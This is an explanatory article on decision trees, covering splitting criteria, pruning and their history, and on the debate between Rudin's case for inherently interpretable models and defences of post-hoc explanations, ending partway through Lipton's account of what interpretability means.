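# Decision trees, models built to be read, and the dispute over what interpretability means

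## How a decision tree is grown and read

A decision tree is a model that predicts something about a case through a sequence of questions. The answers lead to an endpoint, which stores the prediction. Programs have grown such trees from data since the early 1960s. In machine learning, the decision tree is also the standard example of a model that a person can read, which makes it central to a long argument about models used to make predictions about individual people, as banks, hospitals and courts do. Some researchers think people should be able to follow these models from start to finish. Others accept a model too complicated to follow if it predicts better, or if a separate procedure can explain it afterwards. The argument is also partly about words. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton objects that "interpretability" names several different things, and that people often claim it for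 a model without defining it.

Nearly all the trees in this debate come from supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to past cases with recorded outcomes. The facts about a case that the model may use, such as an applicant's income, are the case's features, and the outcome to predict is its label. The cases used for fitting are the training data. Researchers hold back other cases, the test data, to check the model, because it can match its training data perfectly and still predict new cases badly. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, ran this check on a chess problem with 715 distinct descriptions of positions. Trees grown from a random fifth of the descriptions correctly classified over 84% of the rest.

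### Reading one prediction

Here is a small tree, invented for illustration, that a lender might use to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan.

```
Do debt payments exceed 40% of income?
├── No:  Any missed payment in the past year?
│        ├── No:  predict REPAY
│        └── Yes: predict DEFAULT
└── Yes: Five years or more in the same job?
         ├── Yes: predict REPAY
         └── No:  predict DEFAULT
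```

The question at the top is the root, and the end points, which hold the predictions, are the leaves. This tree has four leaves and a depth of two, where depth is the largest number of questions on any path from the root to a leaf.

An applicant spends 30% of her income on debt, missed a payment last spring and has held her job for eight years. The answer to the root question, about debt, is no, so the next question is whether she has missed a payment. She has, so she reaches a leaf that predicts default. Her eight years in the job don't affect the prediction, because the question about jobs is on the other branch.

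There is a geometric way to see the same thing. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, define a tree with L leaves as a function

f(x) = a₁·1[x in A₁] + a₂·1[x in A₂] + … + a_L·1[x in A_L]

where x is the list of feature values and A₁ to A_L are boxes that cover every possible input without overlapping. The bracketed terms equal 1 inside their box and 0 outside it. So for any input exactly one term survives, and the prediction is the number a stored for that box. In a classification tree that number stands for a class, usually the commonest one among the training cases in the leaf. In a regression tree, which predicts a quantity, it is usually their average.

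### Choosing a question

A tree-growing program starts with all the training cases in one group and searches for the question that best separates the outcomes. Suppose the lender has records of ten past applicants, five of whom defaulted. The question about debt payments divides them into two groups of five. Among those above 40%, four defaulted and one repaid; among the others, one defaulted and four repaid. That looks like a useful question, but to compare it with its rivals the program needs a number for how mixed a group is. Two measures are in common use:

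Gini impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the group that belong to each class. Both measures are zero when everyone in the group belongs to the same class and highest when the classes are equally common. Biolab's *Classification Trees*, a teaching text for the data-analysis program Orange, describes the Gini index as the probability that two randomly picked members of the group belong to different classes. (Strictly, the formula allows the same member to be picked twice.) Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

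For the ten applicants together, Gini impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. For each group of five after the split, it is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. The program averages the two groups' impurities, weighted by group size, which here gives 0.32. Entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the question has an information gain of about 0.28 bits. A worse question, such as whether the applicant owns a car, might produce two groups of five, divided 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. Gini impurity would fall only to 0.48, and the program would keep the question about debt.

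Counting mistakes is a poor way to choose splits when one outcome is much more common than the other, as Therneau and Atkinson (2019) explain in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, the guide to a widely used tree program. Suppose only two of the ten applicants defaulted, and a question puts both of them in one group of five. Most applicants in each group still repaid, so the tree predicts "repay" for both groups and makes two mistakes, the same number as before the split. The count shows no improvement, even though the split has separated out five applicants who all repaid. Gini impurity, however, falls from 0.32 to 0.24. The choice between Gini and entropy matters much less. Therneau and Atkinson write that, with two classes, the two measures nearly always lead to the same split.

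After splitting the data, the program repeats the search inside each group. In the high-debt group, the one applicant who repaid is the only one with five years in the same job. In the low-debt group, the one who defaulted is the only one with a missed payment. Questions about these two facts complete the tree shown above, which now classifies all ten applicants correctly. This method is called greedy because the program picks the best question available at each step and never revises an earlier one. It may therefore miss a smaller or more accurate tree.

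The order of the questions in a tree can be a misleading guide to which features matter most. A numerical feature with n distinct values offers n − 1 places to cut, so a feature with many values has more chances to score well by chance. Quinlan describes a medical problem in which the patient's age, recorded in nine ranges, had the highest information gain, although specialists thought other features were more relevant. His remedy, the gain ratio, divides the information gain by the amount of information in the answer, which penalises questions with many possible answers.

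Highly correlated features cause a second difficulty. Loh (2014), in *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, recounts a warning from 1973 that at most one of several such features may appear in the tree. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the absent ones are unimportant. Loh also ran seven tree programs on a classic dataset of measurements from 150 iris flowers. The trees differed in structure but gave the same prediction for a large majority of the flowers.

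### Stopping and pruning

Two of the four leaves in the loan tree rest on a single applicant each. Long tenure in a job may protect borrowers with heavy debts, or that one applicant may have repaid for some other reason. A tree that follows accidents of its training data is overfitted, and it tends to be larger than it should be and less accurate on new cases. Quinlan shows that a single changed label can enlarge a tree. His worked example sorts 14 Saturday mornings, described by their weather, into two classes with a tree of 8 nodes (questions and leaves together). When the label of one morning is changed, the smallest tree that fits the data has 12 nodes.

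One defence is to stop early, by not splitting groups below a certain size or not asking questions whose gain is too small. The gain threshold is hard to set. In Quinlan's experiments, a threshold high enough to exclude irrelevant features also excluded relevant ones, and he had more success with a statistical test of whether a feature was related to the class. Stopping early can also rule out a question that achieves little by itself but would have made a later question very useful.

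The alternative is to grow a tree that is certainly too large and then cut it back. Cost-complexity pruning, the best-known method, scores each candidate by

R_α(T) = R(T) + α·|T|

where R(T) is the tree's error, |T| is its number of leaves and α is a charge per leaf. For the loan tree and its smaller versions, with R(T) as the share of the ten applicants that each gets wrong, the scores come out as follows.

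| Tree | Error R(T) | Score at α = 0.05 | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leaves | 0 | **0.20** | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Three leaves | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Two leaves (debt question only) | 0.2 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 1.00 |
| One leaf (no questions) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | **0.90** |

Pruning selects the tree with the lowest score in each column. This is the full tree when the penalty is below 0.1, a tree with only the debt question when it is between 0.1 and 0.3, and a single leaf with no questions when it is above 0.3.

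Errors on the training data are a poor guide to the best α, because the largest tree always fits those data at least as well as the smaller ones. The usual solution is cross-validation. The program divides the data into, for example, ten parts, grows and prunes trees on nine of them at each candidate value of α, counts the errors on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. Therneau and Atkinson note that the estimated error often has a long flat stretch where the choice of α is close to random. Many users therefore choose the simplest, and so most readable, tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest.

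Pruning can remove much of a tree. Therneau and Atkinson describe a tree for predicting which of 168 cardiac-arrest patients paramedics would revive, with 14 features available for each patient. The full tree had ten leaves, while the pruned tree had four and used three features: the initial heart rhythm, the response to defibrillation and the response to drugs. Of the 25 patients who had a fast or chaotic rhythm from the lower chambers of the heart and improved after defibrillation, 20 were revived. None of the 100 patients who had some other rhythm and did not improve on drugs were revived.

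In another test, the data came from a faulty digital display, with seven lights that were each right 90% of the time and 17 more that flickered at random. The task was to name the digit. The pruned tree had eleven leaves, and none of its questions were about the random lights.

### What the builders of trees wanted from them

The first published program of this kind came out of survey research. In 1963 James Morgan and John Sonquist proposed what became the Automatic Interaction Detector, or AID. Regression, the standard tool, usually assumed that effects were additive and linear. Morgan (2002), in *Draft Announcement on Availability of the Enhanced Search Program*, recalls that with more than 1,000 cases, a researcher no longer needed those assumptions and could search for the best set of subgroups instead. The program was also meant to be recognisable to its users. *Searching for Structure*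 (Sonquist, Baker and Morgan, 1973) describes it as simulating what researchers had been doing with data for years, but with a reproducible strategy stated in advance.

*History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*, by Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara, gives an example in which the program first divided 5,235 heads of families by education. Those with a college degree earned $19.48 an hour on average, and the rest earned $10.81. The program then split the graduates by age, but among everyone else it separated married men from single people. A reader can see from the tree that there is a statistical interaction, meaning that a feature matters differently in different groups. According to the paper, the first splits are "extremely reliable", but the last few may be idiosyncratic unless the user keeps back a sample for testing.

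Statisticians were slow to adopt AID, and Loh cites a 1972 simulation in which it overfitted severely. He credits the revival of interest to *Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone. They came up with the idea of growing a large tree and then pruning it by cross-validation. The book and its method are both known as CART, and readable results were part of the method's appeal. The American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* describes one of their applications, in which hospital researchers had recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart-attack patients and wanted a simple test for who was at risk of dying within 30 days.

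Quinlan came to trees from artificial intelligence. He had higher hopes for their readability and was more disappointed. Expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, needed hundreds or thousands of rules, and interviewing specialists produced only a few a day. His program ID3, which chose its questions by information gain, was a way to get such knowledge from examples. The trees worked, but Quinlan reports that experts who saw trees for their own field "often can identify little familiar material". He considered this the chief obstacle to building large expert systems that way. In a memo from the end of the same year, *Simplifying Decision Trees* (1986), he doubted whether "opaque structures of this kind can be described as knowledge", however well they function.

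Pruning makes trees smaller, but size was only one reason they were hard to understand. Restricting a related program, ASSISTANT, to questions with two possible answers made its trees smaller and more accurate, yet people judged them less intelligible. Quinlan points to the groupings of unrelated values that such questions can produce, and to repeated tests of the same feature. Alen Shapiro had more success breaking a problem into parts that already meant something to an expert. In one case, this turned a large, totally opaque tree into a hierarchy of nine small ones that each made sense.

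Quinlan published C4.5, the successor to ID3, in 1993. It used the gain ratio and a quick formula for pruning. It was fast and predicted well, though Loh notes that its trees were often much larger than those of other methods. So a tree is readable only if it is small and its questions mean something to the reader.

### Rule lists, point scores and additive models

Several other kinds of model share the tree's appeal, and the loan example can show each of them.

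A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the user tries in order until one fits. The following list gives the same predictions as the tree. If debt payments exceed 40% of income and the applicant has under five years in the job, predict default. Otherwise, if debt payments exceed 40%, predict repayment. Otherwise, if there is a missed payment in the past year, predict default. Otherwise, predict repayment. The order matters because the third rule applies only to people who fit neither of the first two. In a rule set, by contrast, each rule states all its conditions. *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1987) describes a way to turn a tree into a small rule set that is usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases.

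A point-scoring system, which like the tree can fit on an index card, adds up points instead of following branches. Suppose it gives an applicant 2 points for debt payments above 40% of income, 2 for a missed payment and 1 for less than five years in the job, and predicts default at 3 points or more. The applicant with the missed payment and eight years in her job scores 2, so this model predicts that she will repay, whereas the tree predicted default.

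A generalized additive model also adds up contributions, but each one comes from a curve instead of a short table of points. One curve shows how risk varies with debt payments, another with years in the job, and a third with missed payments. For the same applicant, the curves might give −0.4 for debt at 30% of income, +1.1 for the missed payment and −0.5 for her time in the job. The total is 0.2, which the logistic function, the standard conversion for such scores, turns into a 55% chance of default. The curves can follow nonlinear patterns in the data. The basic model cannot give a missed payment more weight when debts are high, which a tree does easily, so some versions add a few terms for pairs of features.

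### When one tree becomes hundreds

Single trees are unstable because a modest change in the data can alter an early question and everything below it. Combining many trees reduces this instability. In a random forest, as Loh describes it, the program grows each tree on a random resample of the training data and considers only a random subset of the features at each split, so that the trees differ. It then takes the most common prediction, or the average if it is predicting a quantity. Boosting grows trees in sequence, giving more weight at each step to the cases the previous step got wrong, and adds up their outputs.

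A forest is usually more accurate than a single tree, but it can't be read the way a single tree can. Suppose a forest of 500 trees, each up to ten questions deep, predicts by 290 votes to 210 that the loan applicant will default. That result depends on the answers to as many as 5,000 questions. Her missed payment counts against her in some trees and is never reached in others, and no single path leads to the prediction.

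In principle one could merge the trees into a single large one. But two trees with four leaves each can produce up to 16 combinations of leaves, and ten such trees can produce up to 4¹⁰, or just over a million. Although anyone with the file can print every tree, there is too much to read.

A model made of several thousand trees can still be readable if boosting may use only one feature in each tree. All the trees that use debt then add up to one curve for debt, all those that use job tenure add up to another, and the full sum is a generalized additive model that a person can plot. This is the idea behind the explainable boosting machine. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with fifteen other readable methods. The restriction on the model's form leaves out most interactions between features.

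### Readable models and explained black boxes

A black box is a model whose workings are hidden from its user, either because it is too complex to follow or because someone keeps it secret. An ordinary random forest is a black box because of its complexity. The four-leaf loan tree is simple, but it would be a black box to the applicant if the lender refused to show it to her.

People who want to understand a model's predictions have two broad options. They can use a model that is interpretable by design, with its form restricted during training so that people can read it directly. Or they can train whatever model predicts best and then use a second procedure to generate a post-hoc explanation of its predictions. According to Billa and colleagues, a readable model is an exact description of itself, while post-hoc methods approximate the model they describe and may not accurately reflect how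 it reached a decision.

Two post-hoc methods come up often in this debate. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the black box's output for each. It then fits a simple model, typically a short weighted sum of features, that matches those outputs near that input. A saliency map, used mostly for neural networks that classify images, colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would alter the network's output.

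## The argument for using models people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a prediction could lead to someone being denied a loan, medical care or their freedom, the people responsible should use a model they can read instead of attaching explanations to a black box. In the article, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, she calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. If that is right, a court or a bank usually loses little accuracy by insisting on a readable model. Rudin also describes the problems with relying on explanations and the difficulties of building and selling readable models.

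### Complicated models and secret ones

Rudin points out that complicated black boxes and secret ones cause different problems. A hospital with its own complicated model at least knows which features go into it, and its analysts can study the model's form. Outsiders may be unable to run test cases on a secret model, even a simple one. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could read the model if the company published it.

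A company that wants to keep its model secret also has a reason to make it longer than the task requires, because a rival could work out a very short formula from its outputs.

Post-hoc explanations are meant for complicated models, and they help little when a model is secret. LIME, for instance, has to run the model many times, which an applicant can't do if the lender won't let her query it.

### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

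Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. Her central claim is that such explanations "must be wrong". If a readable explanation matched the black box on every possible input, the lender could use that readable model instead and discard the black box. So if the lender needs the black box, any readable explanation of it must differ from it on some inputs.

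She then considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong the other 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know when it is wrong can't trust it. She concludes that the user can't trust the black box either.

An average agreement of 90% can hide a much higher error rate for some groups. Suppose a lender's black box refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and a simple stand-in model agrees with it about all 800 approvals but only 100 of the refusals. The two models agree in 900 cases, but the stand-in fails to match the black box's decision for half of the refused applicants, who are the people most likely to want an explanation.

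The lender can find those 100 people by comparing the two models' outputs. A stand-in that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is much harder to notice, because its outputs agree with the original model's. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her datasets, so a stand-in that uses race could match most of the predictions. A defendant might then read that the model expects him to be rearrested because he is black, although race is not one of its features. She thinks journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS.

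Rudin's last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, is weaker, because a hospital can test a model on thousands of new patients without explaining a single prediction. Rudin worries that the data may be misleading too. She cites a neural network for chest X-rays, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had learned to use the word "portable" on some images. The word indicated the type of X-ray machine and had no medical content. A model using this shortcut could easily score well in a test on images from the same machines. But Rudin adds that the problem would have been noticed with a readable model, "or even an explainable model". She thereby concedes that an imperfect explanation can sometimes reveal a serious fault.

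### Explanations that claim less

The fidelity argument applies to a stand-in for the whole model, but not to a true statement about one case. The loan tree with four leaves predicts default for anyone with debt payments above 40% of income and under five years in the job, whatever their payment record. That rule is a completely accurate explanation for such an applicant, but it could not replace the tree because it doesn't cover anyone else. Statements of this kind can also be true of a forest of 500 trees, although they are harder to find and check.

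In an appendix, Rudin accepts explanations that leave out part of a model. She imagines a lender whose model has hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. The whole model might take up several pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applies to her. So an explanation of a black box can avoid errors only by being incomplete, and whether an incomplete explanation is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it.

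She would rename approximate explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measure how much such a summary loses by turning it back into a predictor and checking how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs on new data. Their main theoretical result concerns summaries that add up one curve per feature. Each curve shows the average prediction if every case had a given value of that feature. They prove that these curves give the best possible additive summary of the model when the features are statistically independent. Whatever the summary misses comes from interactions between features.

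In an invented example, a black box uses two yes-or-no features, high debt and a missed payment. The features are independent, and each is true of half the applicants.

| Applicant | Black box's risk of default | Additive summary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10% | 0% |
| High debt only | 30% | 40% |
| Missed payment only | 30% | 40% |
| Both problems | 90% | 80% |

The average predicted risk is 40%. High debt raises the average prediction from 20% to 60%, and so does a missed payment, so the summary starts at 40% and adds or subtracts 20 points for each. The black box's predictions have a variance of 0.09 and the summary's errors have a variance of 0.01, so the summary reproduces 1 − 0.01/0.09, or about 89%, of the variance. But it is off by 10 points for every applicant, because it cannot represent the extra risk from having both problems together.

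This result helps both sides. A lender who knows the size of the gap can present the summary honestly, but Selbæk and Hammer point out that an additive model fitted in the first place would give up the same information. The advantage of the black box is that it can still use the interactions, which the curves leave out. The proof also requires independent features, and Selbæk and Hammer found that this condition failed on real data. Choosing a measure of quality is also difficult, because two standard measures in their tests gave a deliberately damaged explanation a better score than the intact one.

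Some philosophers deny that an explanation has to copy a model's reasoning. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when saliency maps accompanied the black box's output. This is evidence that an imperfect explanation can be better than none, but it doesn't count against Rudin's position because the experiment did not include a readable model.

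A footnote by Hatherley and colleagues also shows a limit of their defence. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own role. A lack of money may be a good reason to say no, but finding the money wouldn't change his mind. Similarly, if a lender blamed an applicant's debts when the model had relied on something else, she could pay them off and still not get the loan.

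*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues more broadly that readable models are simplifications too, since they only approximate the world. It concludes that an explanation that approximates a black box is acceptable in science if researchers know its limits and test what it suggests. Its main example is work by Klein and colleagues on pancreas tissue. Explanations of their models led them to measure the distance between fat cells and islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones such as insulin. They found that islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes.

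In that case the explanation supplied a hypothesis and the evidence came from measurements. A refused applicant, however, wants to know why this particular model refused her, and usually nobody will run an experiment to correct a wrong explanation. Oh also cites results that support the fidelity argument, including a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular methods for scoring each feature's influence can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer a neural network's behaviour.

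Even a perfectly faithful explanation has another problem. Many different models can predict equally well, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that such an explanation describes an arbitrary one of them. Another model with nearly the same accuracy might give the same feature the opposite effect. This matters a great deal to a researcher who hopes to learn which features are important, but less to an applicant asking about the model her lender used. Readable trees have the same problem, although Rudin sees an advantage in having several equally accurate trees, since an expert can pick the most readable one.

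### Missing detail, outside knowledge and typing errors

Rudin next objects that an explanation can be correct and still omit what the user needs. She illustrates this with two saliency maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky. One shows the evidence for a husky and the other shows the evidence for a transverse flute, yet they look almost the same. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and the edges in a photograph don't change with the label. So a map can show which parts of the image a network ignores, but not how it uses the rest. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem, and the maps could look just as convincing for a model that was always wrong.

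She also argues that people find it hard to combine an opaque score with facts that are not in the database. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many of them don't know this. A judge who wrongly assumes that the score already covers the crime may give it too little weight. Publishing the list of features would correct that mistake without making the model readable, but the judge still wouldn't know how far to adjust the score. With a short table of points, a judge can at least see how much comparable facts count.

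In her objection about data entry, Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS and supposes that people enter 1% of them incorrectly. She writes that more than half of the forms would then contain an error. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all entries on a form with 130 are correct is 0.99^130, or about 27%, so about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

P(at least one error) = 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.27 = 0.73

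Assuming that 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error, compared with about 3% for a model with three entries. The share of faulty forms would be lower if mistakes were concentrated on a few forms, and many mistakes would not change the final decision. Still, two people with identical histories could get different bail decisions because of a typing error, which Rudin describes as procedural unfairness.

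The calculation supports using short models, whether or not people can read them. A readable model with 130 entries would still have errors on 73% of its forms, while a black box with three entries would have errors on 3%. Readability helps after the form is filled in, because a defendant's lawyer can recalculate the score and see whether a wrong entry changed it. Adding an explanation to a black box may make such checks harder, because people then have two models to troubleshoot.

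### Arguments for keeping black boxes

Rudin regards profit as the biggest obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if customers could use a free rule list instead, and she sees no solution except policy. She also objects that a company can profit from a model and be unaffected by its mistakes, even if an error in an overly complicated score makes a prisoner serve extra years. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter. Its secret model rated the air as good when people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders had no way to find out why.

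Companies also defend secrecy by saying that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so that someone who raises her credit score should also become more creditworthy. This works for features such as debt, but it is less convincing for features that are only correlated with repayment. If people with old email addresses default less often, an applicant could apply with someone else's without becoming any more reliable. Models that rely on correlations and not causes are more exposed to this kind of gaming, and Rudin says elsewhere in the article that some useful models, including those for rearrest, are of this type.

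Another objection is that readable models take more work to build. Restricting a model's form usually makes the fitting problem harder to solve, and someone who knows the field has to decide what a readable model would look like. Rudin answers that the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision far outweighs this extra time, but she admits that many organisations don't have suitable analysts. Readability can also help the people building the model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features. Power engineers could comment on the simpler models, and their comments helped Rudin's team find faults in the data.

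People also credit black boxes with finding hidden patterns. Rudin replies that if a pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, a readable model might use it too. In the example with debt and missed payments, the lender could add one term for the combination and match the black box exactly. This works only when the important patterns are few enough to write down and someone has the skill to find them.

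Counterfactual explanations are a more serious alternative. They describe a change that would have reversed a decision, such as a loan applicant having $1,000 less debt. The lender can check this by running the model again, so the explanation can be accurate while the model stays secret. Rudin questions whether such explanations are useful. The smallest change in the data may not be the easiest one for the applicant, who might find it easier to save money than to get a job that pays $500 more a week, or the reverse. The lender doesn't know which is easier for her, and that could change once she starts trying. Offering her several options would help, but it would not tell her whether the model was treating her fairly.

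Finally, some organisations already depend on old or inaccessible systems. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) objects that these systems can't be made readable by design afterwards, so post-hoc explanations are the only kind available. This is a good reason to study explanations, but it doesn't justify buying another black box. The same paper warns that the mere presence of an explanation can convince people, so an explanation may also make an old system look better than it is. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with five colleagues, adds that reasonable-looking explanations can discourage people from searching for an equally accurate model that they could read.

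### Two proposals for regulation

Rudin doubts that a legal right to an explanation would be enough. She notes that it is unclear whether European data-protection law requires an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. She makes two proposals.

Her stronger proposal would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Sellers of black boxes would be accountable if such a model existed. She suggests replacing the lost licence fees by paying the creator of a readable model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She accepts that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

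The weaker proposal is to require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurately readable methods perform. Customers could then judge whether the difference in accuracy was worth the loss of readability.

The ban would be difficult to enforce, because failing to find a readable model doesn't prove that none exists. Compulsory reporting avoids this problem and forces organisations to look for a readable model, but it would give them little incentive to look hard. Rudin describes the same weakness in academic research, where authors have an incentive to tune rival methods badly so that their own look better. She expects the risk of criticism to keep organisations careful. That risk would depend on outsiders having enough access to the data to repeat the comparison.

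How much the ban would change depends on how often people can find a readable model that is equally accurate. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, write that one can "pretty much always" find one, even for deep neural networks. In a 2025 article, Rudin is more careful about where the claim applies, separating problems with noisy outcomes from those without. Loan default is noisy because two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. She still sees no trade-off between accuracy and readability for most noisy problems with data in tables. Noise leaves many models about equally good, and some of them are likely to be simple.

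She acknowledges that extremely complex neural networks now dominate work on images and language. A readable network could still perform as well, but her argument from noise gives no reason to expect one. A ban would therefore most clearly affect credit scores and predictions of rearrest. A hospital could probably use a black box to read X-rays until someone built a readable model that matched it.

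## Lipton's argument that interpretability is not one thing

A regulator who banned black boxes, as Rudin proposes, would have to decide which models count as readable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton objects that researchers call models interpretable without defining the word, and that they mean different things by it. A model can be interpretable in one sense and not in another, so he thinks it makes little sense to call every decision tree interpretable just because it is a tree. Many researchers have treated it as obvious which models are readable. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) cites a 2007 paper by Kotsiantis that describes decision trees and rule learners as naturally easy to interpret and neural networks as very hard.

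Lipton wrote the paper for a workshop. Two years later he published a longer version under the same title, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), in the magazines *Queue* and *Communications of the ACM*. In both versions he discusses only supervised learning. He relies on examples and his reading of other people's papers, and reports no experiments.

### Why people ask for an interpretation

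The usual measures of a model's quality, such as accuracy, need only its predictions and the true labels. Lipton infers that a hospital or bank that also asks for an interpretation wants something these measures leave out. Sometimes nobody knows how to express the goal as a formula. For example, a hiring model should pick productive people, but it should also be ethical and legal, and no function measures ethics.

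In other cases the test data differ from the conditions in which people will use the model. Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier could learn to label every orange object a basketball and still do well on held-out photographs from the same set, but it would mislabel a photograph of a pumpkin.

Once someone has named the missing goal, they may find that interpretability isn't the best way to reach it. Adding pumpkins to the test photographs would expose the fault without anyone reading the model, and Lipton suggests that better performance measures could close some of these gaps. Other goals can't be met by any interpretation. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) considers the complaint that a lending model doesn't know what a loan is. No explanation technique could give a supervised model that knowledge,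 whether the model is a four-leaf tree or a neural network.

### Five things people want

Lipton lists five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. The earliest version of the paper has only the first four.

Trust is as ambiguous as interpretability. If it means confidence that a model will be accurate, a good test result is enough. If it means feeling at ease with the model, understanding how it works might help, even if that understanding served no other purpose. Trust can also mean confidence that the model will serve the real goal. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime so that a city can decide where to send police officers. People may trust it to forecast accurately but not to account for racial bias in its data or for its own contribution to over-policing some neighbourhoods.

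The 2018 version adds another kind of trust, a willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a doctor and two models each misdiagnose 10 of the same 100 patients. Model A is wrong about the same 10 patients as the doctor, and model B is wrong about 10 others. Replacing the doctor with model B would misdiagnose 10 patients whom the doctor gets right, while model A would add no new mistakes. The two models have the same accuracy score, so the score can't show this difference. A hospital could find it by comparing each model's mistakes with the doctor's, so even this kind of trust doesn't require a readable model.

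Causality matters to researchers who want to learn about the world from a model. A simple regression might show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between the drug thalidomide and birth defects. But supervised models learn associations, which may arise because an unobserved factor causes both variables. Lipton therefore treats an interpretation as a source of hypotheses for scientists to test.

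A readable model may also obscure a cause. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post that Lipton wrote as a doctoral student for the data-science website KDnuggets, describes a linear model that predicts diabetes. If the data include blood glucose, a much better predictor than sugar intake, the model will shift weight to it from sugar intake, which one might expect to have a positive weight. In a model with many features, a feature that ought to have a positive weight may even get a negative one.

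Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions change. Lipton mentions a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. He also discusses credit scores, where borrowers react to the model. FICO, a credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. One feature of its model is the debt ratio, which a borrower can improve by asking for a higher credit limit. Someone who owes $2,000 on a $5,000 limit is using 40% of it. If the bank raises the limit to $10,000, the ratio falls to 20%, even though she has repaid nothing.

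Lipton wrote in a 2017 revision of the paper that the strategies in this example do not change a person's underlying ability to pay, but wrote in the 2018 text that they may. The argument works only with the earlier wording, because a score that rose along with people's ability to pay would still be a good predictor. Rudin responded to worries about gaming by saying that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, but a higher credit limit improves only the ratio.

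A model can be informative when it helps a person make a decision instead of making it for them. A diagnostic model might show a doctor similar past cases, which the doctor could find useful without learning anything about how the model works.

Lipton's example for fairness is the prediction of rearrest, which courts use in deciding whom to detain. High accuracy gives little assurance that these predictions don't discriminate by race. The 2018 version also opens with a loan applicant who was refused and wants reasons, so that she can improve her next application or dispute a false premise. In the 2017 revision, Lipton complained that research on interpretability had hardly addressed this second use, which he calls contestability, but the magazine version omits the complaint.

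Lipton calls the motives for interpretability "diverse and occasionally discordant", and his examples suggest how a choice that serves one of the five aims could hinder another. A lender that publishes its scoring rule makes it easier for applicants to dispute mistakes, but also easier for them to raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy. A scientist studying the effect of diet on diabetes might leave blood glucose out of the model, while a doctor who wants the best prediction would keep it in.

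### Transparency, applied to trees

Lipton sorts the many proposed ways to meet these aims into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works, and post-hoc interpretation covers whatever else people can learn from it. He considers the transparency of the whole model, its parts and the training algorithm.

Lipton calls transparency of the whole model "simulatability." A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition restrict how much its meaning can vary. In the 2016 version, he wrote that most people could simulate a linear model with 20 parameters, and that few would claim anyone could contemplate a thousand at once.

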